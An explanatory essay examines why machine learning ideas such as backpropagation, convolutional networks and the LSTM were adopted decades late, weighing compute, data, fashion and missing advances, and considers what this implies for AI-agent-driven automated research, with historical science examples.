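# Why important machine learning ideas were recognised late, and what that implies for automated research

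## What a recognition lag is and why its cause matters

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. Neural networks are programs built from many simple connected units, and they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Networks trained this way did not become the dominant approach in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with images, until after 2012.

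A recognition lag is the time between the first clear statement of an idea and its wide adoption by the field. Machine learning, the part of AI in which programs improve by fitting themselves to data, has had several long ones. Some researchers attribute them to a shortage of computing power and data, together with fashion and inertia. Others argue that nobody could have known what an idea was worth until other advances arrived. The cause matters for automated research, in which AI agents propose, run and judge machine learning experiments with little human help, because faster experiments would shorten some delays but not others.

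Such delays also occur outside AI. The information scientist Eugene Garfield wrote about "delayed recognition" from 1970 onwards, and in 2004 van Raan coined the name "Sleeping Beauties" for papers that draw citations only after many years. Garfield's first paper directly on the subject, from 1980, was itself a mild case. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), it received 10 citations up to 2004 and then 20 in the four years to 2010.

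### Basic terms

A neural network contains a set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, which set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training means adjusting those numbers until the network gives the right answers. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the total error as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the actual output of unit $j$ on example $c$ and $d_{j,c}$ is the desired output. They then moved every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, and repeated the process. Backpropagation is the part that finds $\partial E/\partial w$ for every weight. It starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the network one layer at a time. The 1986 demonstrations were tiny. One network needed 1,425 passes through 64 patterns to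 learn whether a row of on-off inputs was symmetrical. Another trained on 100 of the 104 facts in a pair of family trees and then completed the remaining four correctly.

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Much of training consists of multiplying matrices. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations in parallel, does this far faster than an ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU).

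An architecture is the plan of a network: what kinds of layers it has and how they connect. A convolutional network, the type widely adopted in computer vision, applies the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and uses learned gates to control what its memory keeps and drops. A Transformer takes in the whole sequence at once and computes how much each item should count in interpreting every other item. The same architecture can be built at different sizes. Understanding AI's newsletter history *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998, with seven layers and 60,000 parameters, to the 2012 network AlexNet, with eight layers and 60 million parameters. The two had few architectural differences.

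A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare their methods. In the 2000s, computer vision researchers used Caltech 101, which has 9,000 images in 101 categories. Its much larger successor was ImageNet, whose yearly contest used over a million images in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as right if the true label was among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, reported an error of 18.9% by that rule on the contest's 2010 data.

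### Three dates and the length of a lag

Three dates define a recognition lag: the first statement of the idea, the first convincing result, and wide adoption. People can reasonably disagree about all three, and for neural networks the choice of dates greatly changes the length of the lag.

The date of adoption is the easiest to establish. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, records that entries built on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, won in 2010 and 2011. A large convolutional network won in 2012, and the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. So 2013 is a reasonable date for their adoption in computer vision.

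The first statement of backpropagation is harder to date, because the method had more than one inventor. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay on how hardware affects which research ideas succeed, puts the invention in 1963 and treats the versions of 1976 and the 1980s as reinventions. It dates the pairing of backpropagation with convolutional networks to 1989. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and LeCun had independently found variants of the method.

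Which result counts as convincing depends on who needed convincing. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI. But attempts on larger and more complex images went badly, so a vision researcher in 1998 could reasonably have called cheque reading a special case. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes another date, 2011, when convolutional networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest with half the human error rate. He rejects the claim that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned such networks until 2012. Schmidhuber's own group built the winning system, so he has a stake in the date, but the contest was public and came a year before AlexNet.

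| Date | Event | Years to adoption in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Backpropagation invented, on Hooker's dating | 50 |
| 1986 | Rumelhart and colleagues publish their version | 27 |
| 1989 | Backpropagation paired with convolutional networks | 24 |
| mid-1990s | Banks use convolutional networks on cheques | about 18 |
| 2011 | Traffic-sign contest | 2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | 1 |

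The middle date, when the first convincing result appeared, divides the lag into the years before anyone had good evidence for the idea and the years when the evidence existed but most of the field did not act on it. If the lag starts in 1986 and AlexNet counts as the first convincing result, the 27 years divide into 26 and 1, which looks like an idea that did not work yet. If cheque reading counts instead, they divide into roughly 9 and 18, which looks like neglect by the field. The choice of this date often does much to determine what seems to have caused the delay.

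Citation counts offer a way round such choices. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, $c_0$, to its best year, $c_{t_m}$, and added up how far the real citations $c_t$ fell short of that line $\ell_t$:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}$$

"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" measures delayed recognition with a score, $B$, based on how far a paper's citation curve falls below a straight line drawn from its publication to its citation peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero, and one that nobody cites for decades before a sudden burst scores very high. The "awakening" is the year when the curve lies furthest from the line. Scores for 22 million papers formed a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary papers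 and Sleeping Beauties, whereas earlier studies, which had picked their own thresholds, had reported delayed recognition as rare. Chance does not explain the high scores. When physics citations were reshuffled at random, the highest value of $B$ was 30, against 1,722 for a real 1951 paper that took off in 1994.

The measure suits papers that get little notice for years and then become popular once. The 1986 paper set off a wave of enthusiasm that faded and then returned after 2012. The formula divides by each year's citations, so early popularity lowers the score, and $B$ would probably understate this delay. Citations also track attention, and a field can discuss an idea for years without using it.

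### Four possible causes

*Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists conservatism in the community, errors of judgement and the time a discipline needs to mature among the recognised causes of delayed recognition. Machine learning results depend heavily on compute and data, so in this field it is more useful to distinguish between too little compute, too little data, neglect by the community, and missing complementary advances. Saying that one of these caused a delay is a counterfactual claim that the idea would have been recognised sooner if that one thing had been different.

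A method lacked compute if it would have beaten its rivals on a much faster machine, with the method and its original dataset unchanged. This is hard to test because the amount of compute needed depends on the type of chip. Hooker cites a 2012 Google network that learned to classify cats using 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and she concedes that it is hard to model whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

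The opposite experiment, which tests whether too little data caused the lag, would give the researchers of the time a far larger dataset but the same computers. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) explains why this could change which type of model looks best. One type may do better with few examples while another overtakes it once examples are plentiful, and deep networks, those with many layers, generally belong to the second type. A field with small datasets that prefers the first type is therefore reading its evidence correctly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*, the quantum-computing pioneer attributes most of the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to some 180,000 protein structures that cost several billion dollars and took decades of laboratory work.

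Neglect covers fashion, inertia and failure to look. The delay was avoidable if a competent team that took the idea seriously would have succeeded with the machines, data and neighbouring methods that already existed. The best evidence is a hindsight reconstruction, in which someone rebuilds the old result with the resources of its period. But the rebuilder also has present-day knowledge, which the first researchers may have needed and lacked.

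Low attention alone does not prove neglect. Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition needed no special chip, and Garfield was famous in his field, but the data needed to study the topic may have been missing. Ke and colleagues point out that early studies of delayed recognition used very small datasets, and large citation databases may have made the topic worth pursuing. They also found the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics among the top Sleeping Beauties in physics, and suggest that a "premature" topic can fail to attract interest even when its authors have strong reputations.

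A complementary advance is another result, tool, dataset or machine that an idea needs before it can show its worth. Because this definition also covers chips and datasets, it helps to count too little compute or data as a shortage, and to keep "missing complementary advance" for something that did not yet exist in any quantity. An idea lacked a complementary advance if it would have failed even with all the compute, data and goodwill of its period, but would have worked with the later advance added. Darwin's theory of natural selection is an example from outside computing. Natural selection needs at least tens of millions of years to operate, and geologists such as Charles Lyell did not establish that the Earth was old enough until the early nineteenth century. Nielsen thinks this really did hold the theory back.

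Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggests that when an idea goes undiscovered for ages and then several people find it independently at about the same time, some building block had probably been missing. His example is natural selection, which Darwin and Alfred Wallace reached in this way. The cluster of backpropagation discoveries around 1985 fits this pattern. Hooker's dates of 1963 and 1976 do not, unless the missing piece was a reason to care about the method, which arrived in the 1980s.

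These causes rarely come singly, and Hooker borrows the "Anna Karenina principle" to make the point: a deficiency in any one of several factors is enough to doom an endeavour. Suppose that an idea needs enough compute, which arrives at time $t_c$, enough data, which arrives at $t_d$, and a complementary advance, which arrives at $t_a$. Suppose also that neglect adds $n$ years after everything is in place. The adoption date is then roughly

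$$T = \max(t_c, t_d, t_a) + n$$

Taking the maximum means that only the last factor to arrive sets the date, so speeding up any other saves no time. If an idea needed both compute and data and had neither, supplying just one would have changed nothing. Counterfactuals that supply one factor at a time can therefore make it seem that no factor caused the delay.

### What automated research could and could not shorten

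Quicker experiments affect $n$ most directly. An agent can try an unfashionable method for the price of the machine time, and no researcher has to risk a career on it. Quicker experiments can also bring $t_a$ forward, but only where experiments can find the missing advance. Dotan and Milli give the example of a change to the simple mathematical function that each unit applies to its input. Many consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning.

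Automated research does much less to relieve shortages of compute and data. Agents use compute to run experiments, and they relieve a shortage of it only if they find methods that need less. According to figures Hooker gave in 2020, a next-generation chip took two to three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to develop. Data such as the protein structures used to train AlphaFold come from laboratories, so their supply is limited by how fast laboratories can work.

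Some delays come from the verification loop, the path from proposing an idea to learning whether it was right. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift, and astronomers first measured that shift in 1838. More experiments in his time would not have helped, because the measurement needed a better instrument. But astronomers had accepted the idea long before 1838, so people do not always wait for the decisive test before adopting an idea. Part of the delay came from judgement, and whether AI systems can supply that judgement is a separate question from how fast they run experiments. Nielsen reports something similar among programmers who work with AI, who can now build a prototype in three hours instead of three weeks but run short of good design ideas.

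Blaming a recognition lag on compute, data and fashion is less informative than it sounds, because automation would affect these causes very differently. Suppose a lag lasted 26 years, and the field spent 20 of them waiting for chips and images and 6 ignoring a method that already worked. Faster testing could have saved at most 6 years. If the field had instead waited for 6 years and ignored the method for 20, faster testing could have saved up to 20. The explanation fits both histories, so we can't use it alone to predict what automated research would do.

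The division between shortage and fashion is also not fixed. Dotan and Milli argue that commitment to a type of model leads people to build the tools it needs. As deep learning grew popular, for example, Facebook and Google wrote software that made networks easier to build, and companies designed chips for the calculations that networks use. If they are right, neglect caused some of the earlier shortage. A small experiment on the machines of 1990 would not have ended that shortage unless its result had persuaded someone to pay for better machines.

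## The case that compute, data and fashion caused the delays

By 1989 LeCun had used backpropagation to train a convolutional network that read handwritten digits, and the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was also convolutional. People who blame compute, data and fashion for the delay argue that if the method changed so little in 23 years, something else must have held it back. In a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton told his students that researchers had given up backpropagation in the 1990s because computers were too slow and datasets too small, and that the explanation popular at the time was largely wrong.

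### The hardware lottery

Hooker makes the fullest case that hardware contributed to the delays. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and between 1980 and 2010 the performance of microprocessors rose roughly a thousandfold. If a firm spent years on a chip for one kind of calculation, the next general-purpose processor might outperform it, so manufacturers kept to processors that could run any program. Machine learning researchers had no say in chip design, so they worked around the hardware they had.

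Those processors happened to suit neural networks badly. A CPU works through a varied list of instructions a few at a time and fetches its data from a separate memory through one narrow channel, a limit that engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. One of AlexNet's layers shows why this matters. It has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so about 16.8 million weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 67 megabytes, far more than a CPU of the 1990s could keep in the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units. To process one image, the CPU would have to fetch every weight through the channel and then use it for a single multiplication and a single addition. A calculation that needs $F$ operations and moves $B$ bytes takes at least

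$$t \ge \max\left(\frac{F}{P}, \frac{B}{W}\right)$$

seconds, where $P$ is the number of operations the processor can perform per second and $W$ is the number of bytes the channel can carry per second. When the second term is larger, faster arithmetic saves no time. Hooker concludes that it simply wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. That is too strong, since LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had seven layers, but CPUs did make it impractical to train networks that were both deep and large.

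In essays from the early 1980s, Hinton and others argued that neural networks would need machines that do a great many calculations at once. Several groups built such machines, but on Hooker's account, most of those that reached real use, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, favoured logic programming, in which a program derives answers from stated facts and rules. Later chips for neural networks, such as the Analog Neural Network Chip of 1991 and HipNet-1 of 1998, did not last, because every revision required custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out.

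Programming languages also contributed to the delays. Until the mid-1990s most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited logic. Anyone who wanted a neural network usually wrote it in a lower-level language such as C++. A neural network toolbox for the numerical language Matlab came out in the early 1990s, but a wider range of dedicated software, including Torch, appeared only in the 2000s.

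GPUs removed the hardware obstacle by accident. Gamers bought them because video games repeat the same simple operations across a whole screen, and the same chips also suit matrix multiplication. Researchers were trying neural networks on GPUs by the mid-2000s. Hooker calls this a fluke because the timing had little to do with the merits of neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, describes such luck as double-edged because it speeds up work that suits the machines, as it did for deep learning after AlexNet, and holds back work that does not.

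Neural networks lost a lottery in the 1990s and won one in 2012, but the winner of a lottery need not be better than its rivals. Their success on GPUs therefore doesn't prove that they deserved to win earlier. It does suggest that they would have been useful earlier if suitable machines had come sooner, and that is enough to explain the delay.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Many people had high hopes for backpropagation in the 1980s and were later disappointed. Networks with many layers should have given the most impressive results, but they proved very hard to train. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues say many researchers concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. They call this a mistake and say that such networks needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

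From the late 1990s many researchers moved to support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM takes examples $x_i$ from two classes, labelled $y_i = +1$ or $y_i = -1$, and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In its simplest form it solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $w$ and $b$ fix the position of the boundary. This problem has one best answer, and training reliably finds it. A neural network comes with no such guarantee, because its error can have many low points and training may settle in a poor one.

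In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) blame several popular errors for the delay, including the fear of poor low points. Another error came from misusing statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a model fitted to examples will also work on new cases. Researchers took it to mean that a network with many weights must overfit, which means memorising its examples and failing on new ones. So they kept their networks small, and as a result saw little evidence against this belief.

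The missing resources arrived within about three years of each other. In late 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics, but few people wanted it. Understanding AI reports that Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser with CUDA in 2009, and Hinton told about a thousand machine learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

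The images came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who began the ImageNet project at Princeton in 2007. She and her student Jia Deng first planned to have undergraduates check the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. The finished dataset had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li later said, "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data." A mentor had told her that she was taking the idea too far, and in 2009 the main computer vision conference gave ImageNet a poster slot instead of a talk.

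AlexNet combined a large dataset with GPU computing. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, making about 90 passes through the set. The network was too big for one GPU's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split it across two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, and training took five to six days. Their entry in the 2012 contest had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full 15 million images. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

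This was far out of reach in the 1990s. According to Understanding AI, these GPUs were hundreds of times faster than a CPU. If they were 200 times faster, one training run would have taken about three years on a 2012 CPU and far longer on a CPU from the 1990s.

The data fell short by a similar margin. Krizhevsky and colleagues estimate that each ImageNet label supplies 10 bits of information, since it picks one of 1,000 categories. Their training set therefore supplied about 12 million bits for a network with 60 million weights. They say this was too little to prevent serious overfitting without measures such as training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. By the same method, Caltech 101 supplied about 60,000 bits. A network of AlexNet's size would have had a thousand weights for every bit, compared with about one for LeCun's 1998 network. The comparison is crude because a weight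 and a bit are not equivalent, but it suggests that small networks suited the datasets of the time.

### The LSTM and neural translation

Networks that read sequences also took a long time to be recognised. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 to solve a problem in training such networks. Backpropagation carries the error signal back through every step of the sequence, multiplying it by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9, after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from events that far back. The LSTM's memory cell passes its contents from one step to the next with a factor of one, or close to it, so the signal survives.

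LSTM networks spread slowly. They won contests in reading connected handwriting in 2009, twelve years after they were introduced, and became central to machine translation only from 2014. Hardware explains this delay less well than it explains the delay for convolutional networks. An LSTM must process a sequence one step at a time, so a GPU cannot work on all the steps at once, a limit the Transformer later removed. A GPU can still process many sequences at once, so faster chips did help. But no single event comparable to the release of ImageNet marks when the LSTM had enough data and compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the 17-year delay came from shortages and how much from neglect.

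Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco proposed translating with neural networks in the same year, 1997. For most of the next two decades the field used statistical translation, which estimates from large collections of translated text how words and phrases correspond. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how benchmarks steer research, explains how a rival method can stay behind for so long. The established method benefits from years of tuned settings, training recipes and supporting software. A newcomer has to rebuild much of that support to be comparable, and few people will do this work for a method that is losing. Neural translation won on benchmarks only once compute, data and training methods had matured enough for it to compete quickly.

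This is the most plausible mechanism for the fashion explanation because it doesn't need anyone to be prejudiced. Each researcher picks the method with the better score, that method gets the tuning, and the gap persists for reasons that have little to do with how well the two methods could perform with equal effort. But the same paper credits benchmarks with eventually validating neural translation, and much of what the new method lacked in 1997 was compute and data that nobody had.

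### Evidence of fashion

The most systematic evidence comes from NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft, 2003) reports that the conference's organisers had pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods in the title were more likely to be. This gave ambitious young researchers good reason to leave neural networks, though it doesn't prove prejudice, since the stronger groups may already have left the topic.

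Krizhevsky and colleagues describe a more direct example. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from researchers whose approach later prevailed, but if it is accurate, no error rate could have answered the objection, because the reviewers wanted a system that people had designed by hand and could explain.

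Conference workshops are weaker evidence of hostility to deep learning than they first appear. A deep learning workshop met on 6 December 2007, the afternoon before the official NIPS workshops, and a commenter on the blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days* asked why the organisers had turned the proposal down. The post attributed the arrangement to having too many interesting workshops for two days, and NIPS's *Neuro Thursday* page openly listed the event as a "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting". Braun (2008), in *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop*, recounts that a workshop on open-source machine learning software also failed to get into the 2005 programme, met a day early as a satellite event, and won a place the following year. Crowding explains both cases about as well as hostility does.

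Two written bets from 1995 show what people at the centre of the dispute believed. Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs department where LeCun worked, bet Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the SVM, a dinner that by 2000 theorists would be able to explain why large neural networks trained on large datasets work well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use networks like those of 1995. Both lost. Hinton ended his lecture on the ups and downs of back propagation with these bets, to show how wrong people had been. But Jackel and Vapnik were arguing mainly about theory, and neither bet was about how fast computers would become or how many labelled pictures there would be.

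Neural networks had fallen from favour once before. Olazaran (1993), a sociological history, describes how researchers almost abandoned them in the second half of the 1960s and reopened the question nearly 20 years later. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI scientist, and Seymour Papert had proved that shallow networks could not handle complex tasks. Leech and colleagues say that this convinced two generations of researchers to avoid neural networks altogether, although the proof did not cover deep ones. Leech and colleagues also quote Minsky telling one presenter, "This is an idea with no future." Braun (2013) remembers favour at NIPS shifting in later decades from kernel learning, which includes SVMs, to non-parametric Bayesian methods and then back to deep learning. This is one attendee's impression, but it fits the pattern in the titles.

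### Whether the sceptics were reasonable

A defender of the sceptics can point out that SVMs did score well. Simard and colleagues compared the error rates of several methods on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. All the methods trained on extra, artificially distorted copies of the digits. Affine distortions shift, rotate or skew the whole digit, and elastic distortions also bend it to imitate the small wobbles of a writer's hand.

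| Method | Distortion used in training | Errors in 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Affine | 140 |
| LeCun's convolutional network (LeNet-5) | Affine | 80 |
| Virtual SVM | Affine | 60 |
| New convolutional network (Simard and colleagues) | Affine | 60 |
| New convolutional network (Simard and colleagues) | Elastic | 40 |

Before 2003 the best SVM on this list made 20 fewer errors than LeNet-5. The new network tied with that SVM when both used affine distortions, and pulled ahead only with elastic distortions, which no SVM in the comparison had used. A researcher who chose SVMs for reading digits therefore lost very little. Lotfi and colleagues describe the move to SVMs as "locally rational but ultimately misleading", and these results support the "locally rational" part. But convolutional networks were never far behind, so researchers had no good reason to abandon them. Simard and colleagues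 thought that engineers avoided these networks because they seemed complicated to program, and that research had slowed because people believed good results took "arcane black magic". Their own network needed no special techniques. It also did better than similar networks from eight years earlier, possibly because hardware had become about 30 times faster.

Vision researchers also objected, reasonably, that the digit benchmark was a toy. They wanted results on photographs like those they worked with, and at least one of them told Hinton so. This explains why a strong result in 2011 had little effect. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, from Schmidhuber's group, trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs and achieved the best published error rates on three benchmarks: 0.35% on MNIST, 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 2.53% on NORB, a set of photographs of toy figures.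 None of these resembled ordinary photographs of cluttered scenes. When AlexNet supplied the evidence the sceptics had asked for, they first questioned whether it would carry over to other tasks, then ran their own experiments. Most switched within a year or two, sooner than they would have if they had simply been prejudiced.

But researchers had not looked for the evidence. ImageNet was public from 2009 and its contest ran in 2010 and 2011, yet nobody entered a deep neural network until Hinton's team did in 2012, using two graphics cards made for gamers. For the first two contests at least, the hardware and images were available, but the field lacked someone willing to try.

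Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, gives most of the credit for AlexNet to people outside the dispute. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* he says that LeCun would have found its architecture and training algorithm "extremely recognizable" in 1989. Since then, thousands of engineers had made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and had built GPUs, CUDA, Mechanical Turk and Google Image Search, which supplied candidate pictures for ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did what he calls the "final assembly". He can't think of any one thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, beyond encouraging large organisations to keep improving shared tools. This supports the compute and data parts of the explanation and weakens the fashion part, because even an enthusiastic field would have lacked most of these tools in 2002.

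### What the argument implies for automated research

People who accept this explanation often conclude that if the field left good ideas unused for decades, AI agents could shorten the delay by searching the literature and testing the neglected ones. The argument depends on each of the following premises.

1. The literature held workable ideas long before the field used them. Backpropagation, convolutional networks, the LSTM and neural translation were all in print by 1997.
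2. They lacked compute, data or people willing to test them, and needed no further important discovery.
3. Today's literature contains ideas in the same position.
4. People leave such ideas untested mainly because a test costs months of work and some professional risk, and agents make it cheap.
5. A test small enough to be cheap can show which of these ideas are good.
6. Whoever controls the large computers will act on the results.

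The history supports the premise that the ideas were already in print, but it gives much less support to the last two premises. The field already had good results from tests that needed little compute, such as the digit network of 2003 and the benchmark records of 2011, but most vision researchers did not change course until someone produced a large result on photographs.

The dates also limit how much time quicker testing could have saved. CUDA came out in late 2006, ImageNet in 2009 and AlexNet in 2012, so a willing team could have combined GPUs and ImageNet up to three years earlier. Mechanical Turk had been running since about 2005, so if the field had believed in the value of data, it might have had ImageNet by 2007. That would raise the saving to five of the 26 years between 1986 and 2012. But GPUs in 2007 were slower and had less memory than the ones used to train AlexNet, so the network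 would have been smaller and its win less striking. AlexNet also relied on two techniques that Hinton and his students had introduced or promoted only in 2010 and 2012, a simpler function for each unit and a method called dropout that limits overfitting. If AlexNet could not have won without them, quicker testing would have saved almost no time.

Hooker's remedy for such delays is to make it cheaper and faster to explore combinations of hardware, software and algorithm. Agents could help with the software, for instance by rewriting a method to run well on several kinds of chip, which she says takes increasingly specialised skill. But agents that run their tests on today's GPUs would favour methods that suit GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chips built for Transformers may already be drawing attention away from alternatives such as text diffusion. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual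 design for vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs. An agent that tested such a design on a GPU and dropped it for being slow would repeat the mistake researchers made with neural networks on CPUs.

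## The case that an idea's value could not be known in advance

An agent that dropped capsule networks because they ran slowly on a GPU would be making a mistake that someone else could catch. The rival explanation of late recognition is that an idea's value depends partly on advances nobody has made yet, so researchers who pass it over may be judging it correctly by everything they can know. Dwarkesh Patel made a general case for this view in a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, following his interview with Michael Nielsen.

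### Verification loops that last for decades

Patel argues that verifying a scientific idea can take decades or centuries, and that experiments often fail to settle which of several theories is right. Patel is responding to a common expectation about AI. AI systems have become very good at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. Quick checks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. Because scientists can also check their ideas, by experiment, people expect AI to excel at scientific discovery too. Wei makes a related point about everyday hypotheses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

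In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Nielsen explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that leading physicists took this to rule out only some theories of the ether and went on developing others, though popular accounts often treat it as the end of the ether. Michelson believed in the ether until he died. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and arrived at the equations that Einstein's special relativity would also use. Most physicists preferred Einstein's interpretation well before experiments around 1940 showed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly, as relativity predicts.

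Sometimes better evidence even counts against a good idea for a while. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Most measurements fitted, but chlorine came out at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction removed them. Then they suggested that weights might come in simple fractions, and more careful measurement gave 35.46, which fitted worse. Almost a century after Prout, scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Chlorine has about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, and

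$$\frac{3\times 35 + 37}{4} = 35.5.$$

A model trained in 1900 to fit the measured atomic weights would have learned to reject Prout's idea, and more precise measurements would have made it reject the idea more strongly.

### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Patel's main example is the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model of the planets. In the second century AD, Ptolemy put the Earth at rest in the middle and had each planet move around a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle. This explained retrograde motion, the weeks when a planet appears to go backwards across the sky. The epicycle's centre moved at a steady rate only as seen from a point away from the middle, called the equant. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun in the middle. He disliked the equant because it broke the rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, so he dropped it and had to add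 small circles to compensate.

According to Patel, Copernicus's model was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler. Historians agree that it was no simpler. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted the circles that each system needed for the planets' motion along the sky and found 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. But Patel also attributes Ptolemy's accuracy to millennia of added epicycles, which Gingerich shows is a myth. He recomputed the tables that European astronomers used around 1500 and found that they were based on Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet.

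The claim about accuracy needs more qualification. Gingerich compared sixteenth-century predictions with modern calculations and found that errors in Mars's position reached about 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon, both before and after Copernicus. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* uses the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who checked both theories against his own observations between 1564 and 1601.

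| What Tycho compared | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 148 | 30 | 116 | 2 |
| Longitude of the Sun, Mercury and Venus | 135 | 84 | 46 | 5 |
| Longitude of the Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Latitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 132 | 84 | 46 | 2 |
| Latitude of Mercury, Venus and the Moon | 66 | 34 | 30 | 2 |

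Copernicus did much better on the longitudes of the outer planets, including 51 of the 59 comparisons for Mars. Ptolemy did better on their latitudes and on the Sun, so neither model was more accurate overall. There was also less evidence than the counts suggest, because 31 of the Mars comparisons use observations that Tycho made in just two years, often on neighbouring nights when the errors were nearly the same. In August 1593 both models misplaced Mars by 4 to 5 degrees. Gingerich notes elsewhere that errors this large returned for a few weeks every 32 years, and that astronomers had apparently missed them for centuries.

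Even with all this evidence, historians have changed their minds. In 1957 Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, judged the tables based on Copernicus measurably better for most uses. By the time of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he thought Ptolemy's predictions of the planets were as good as those of Copernicus. An astronomer in 1543, two decades before Tycho's first comparison, had far less evidence.

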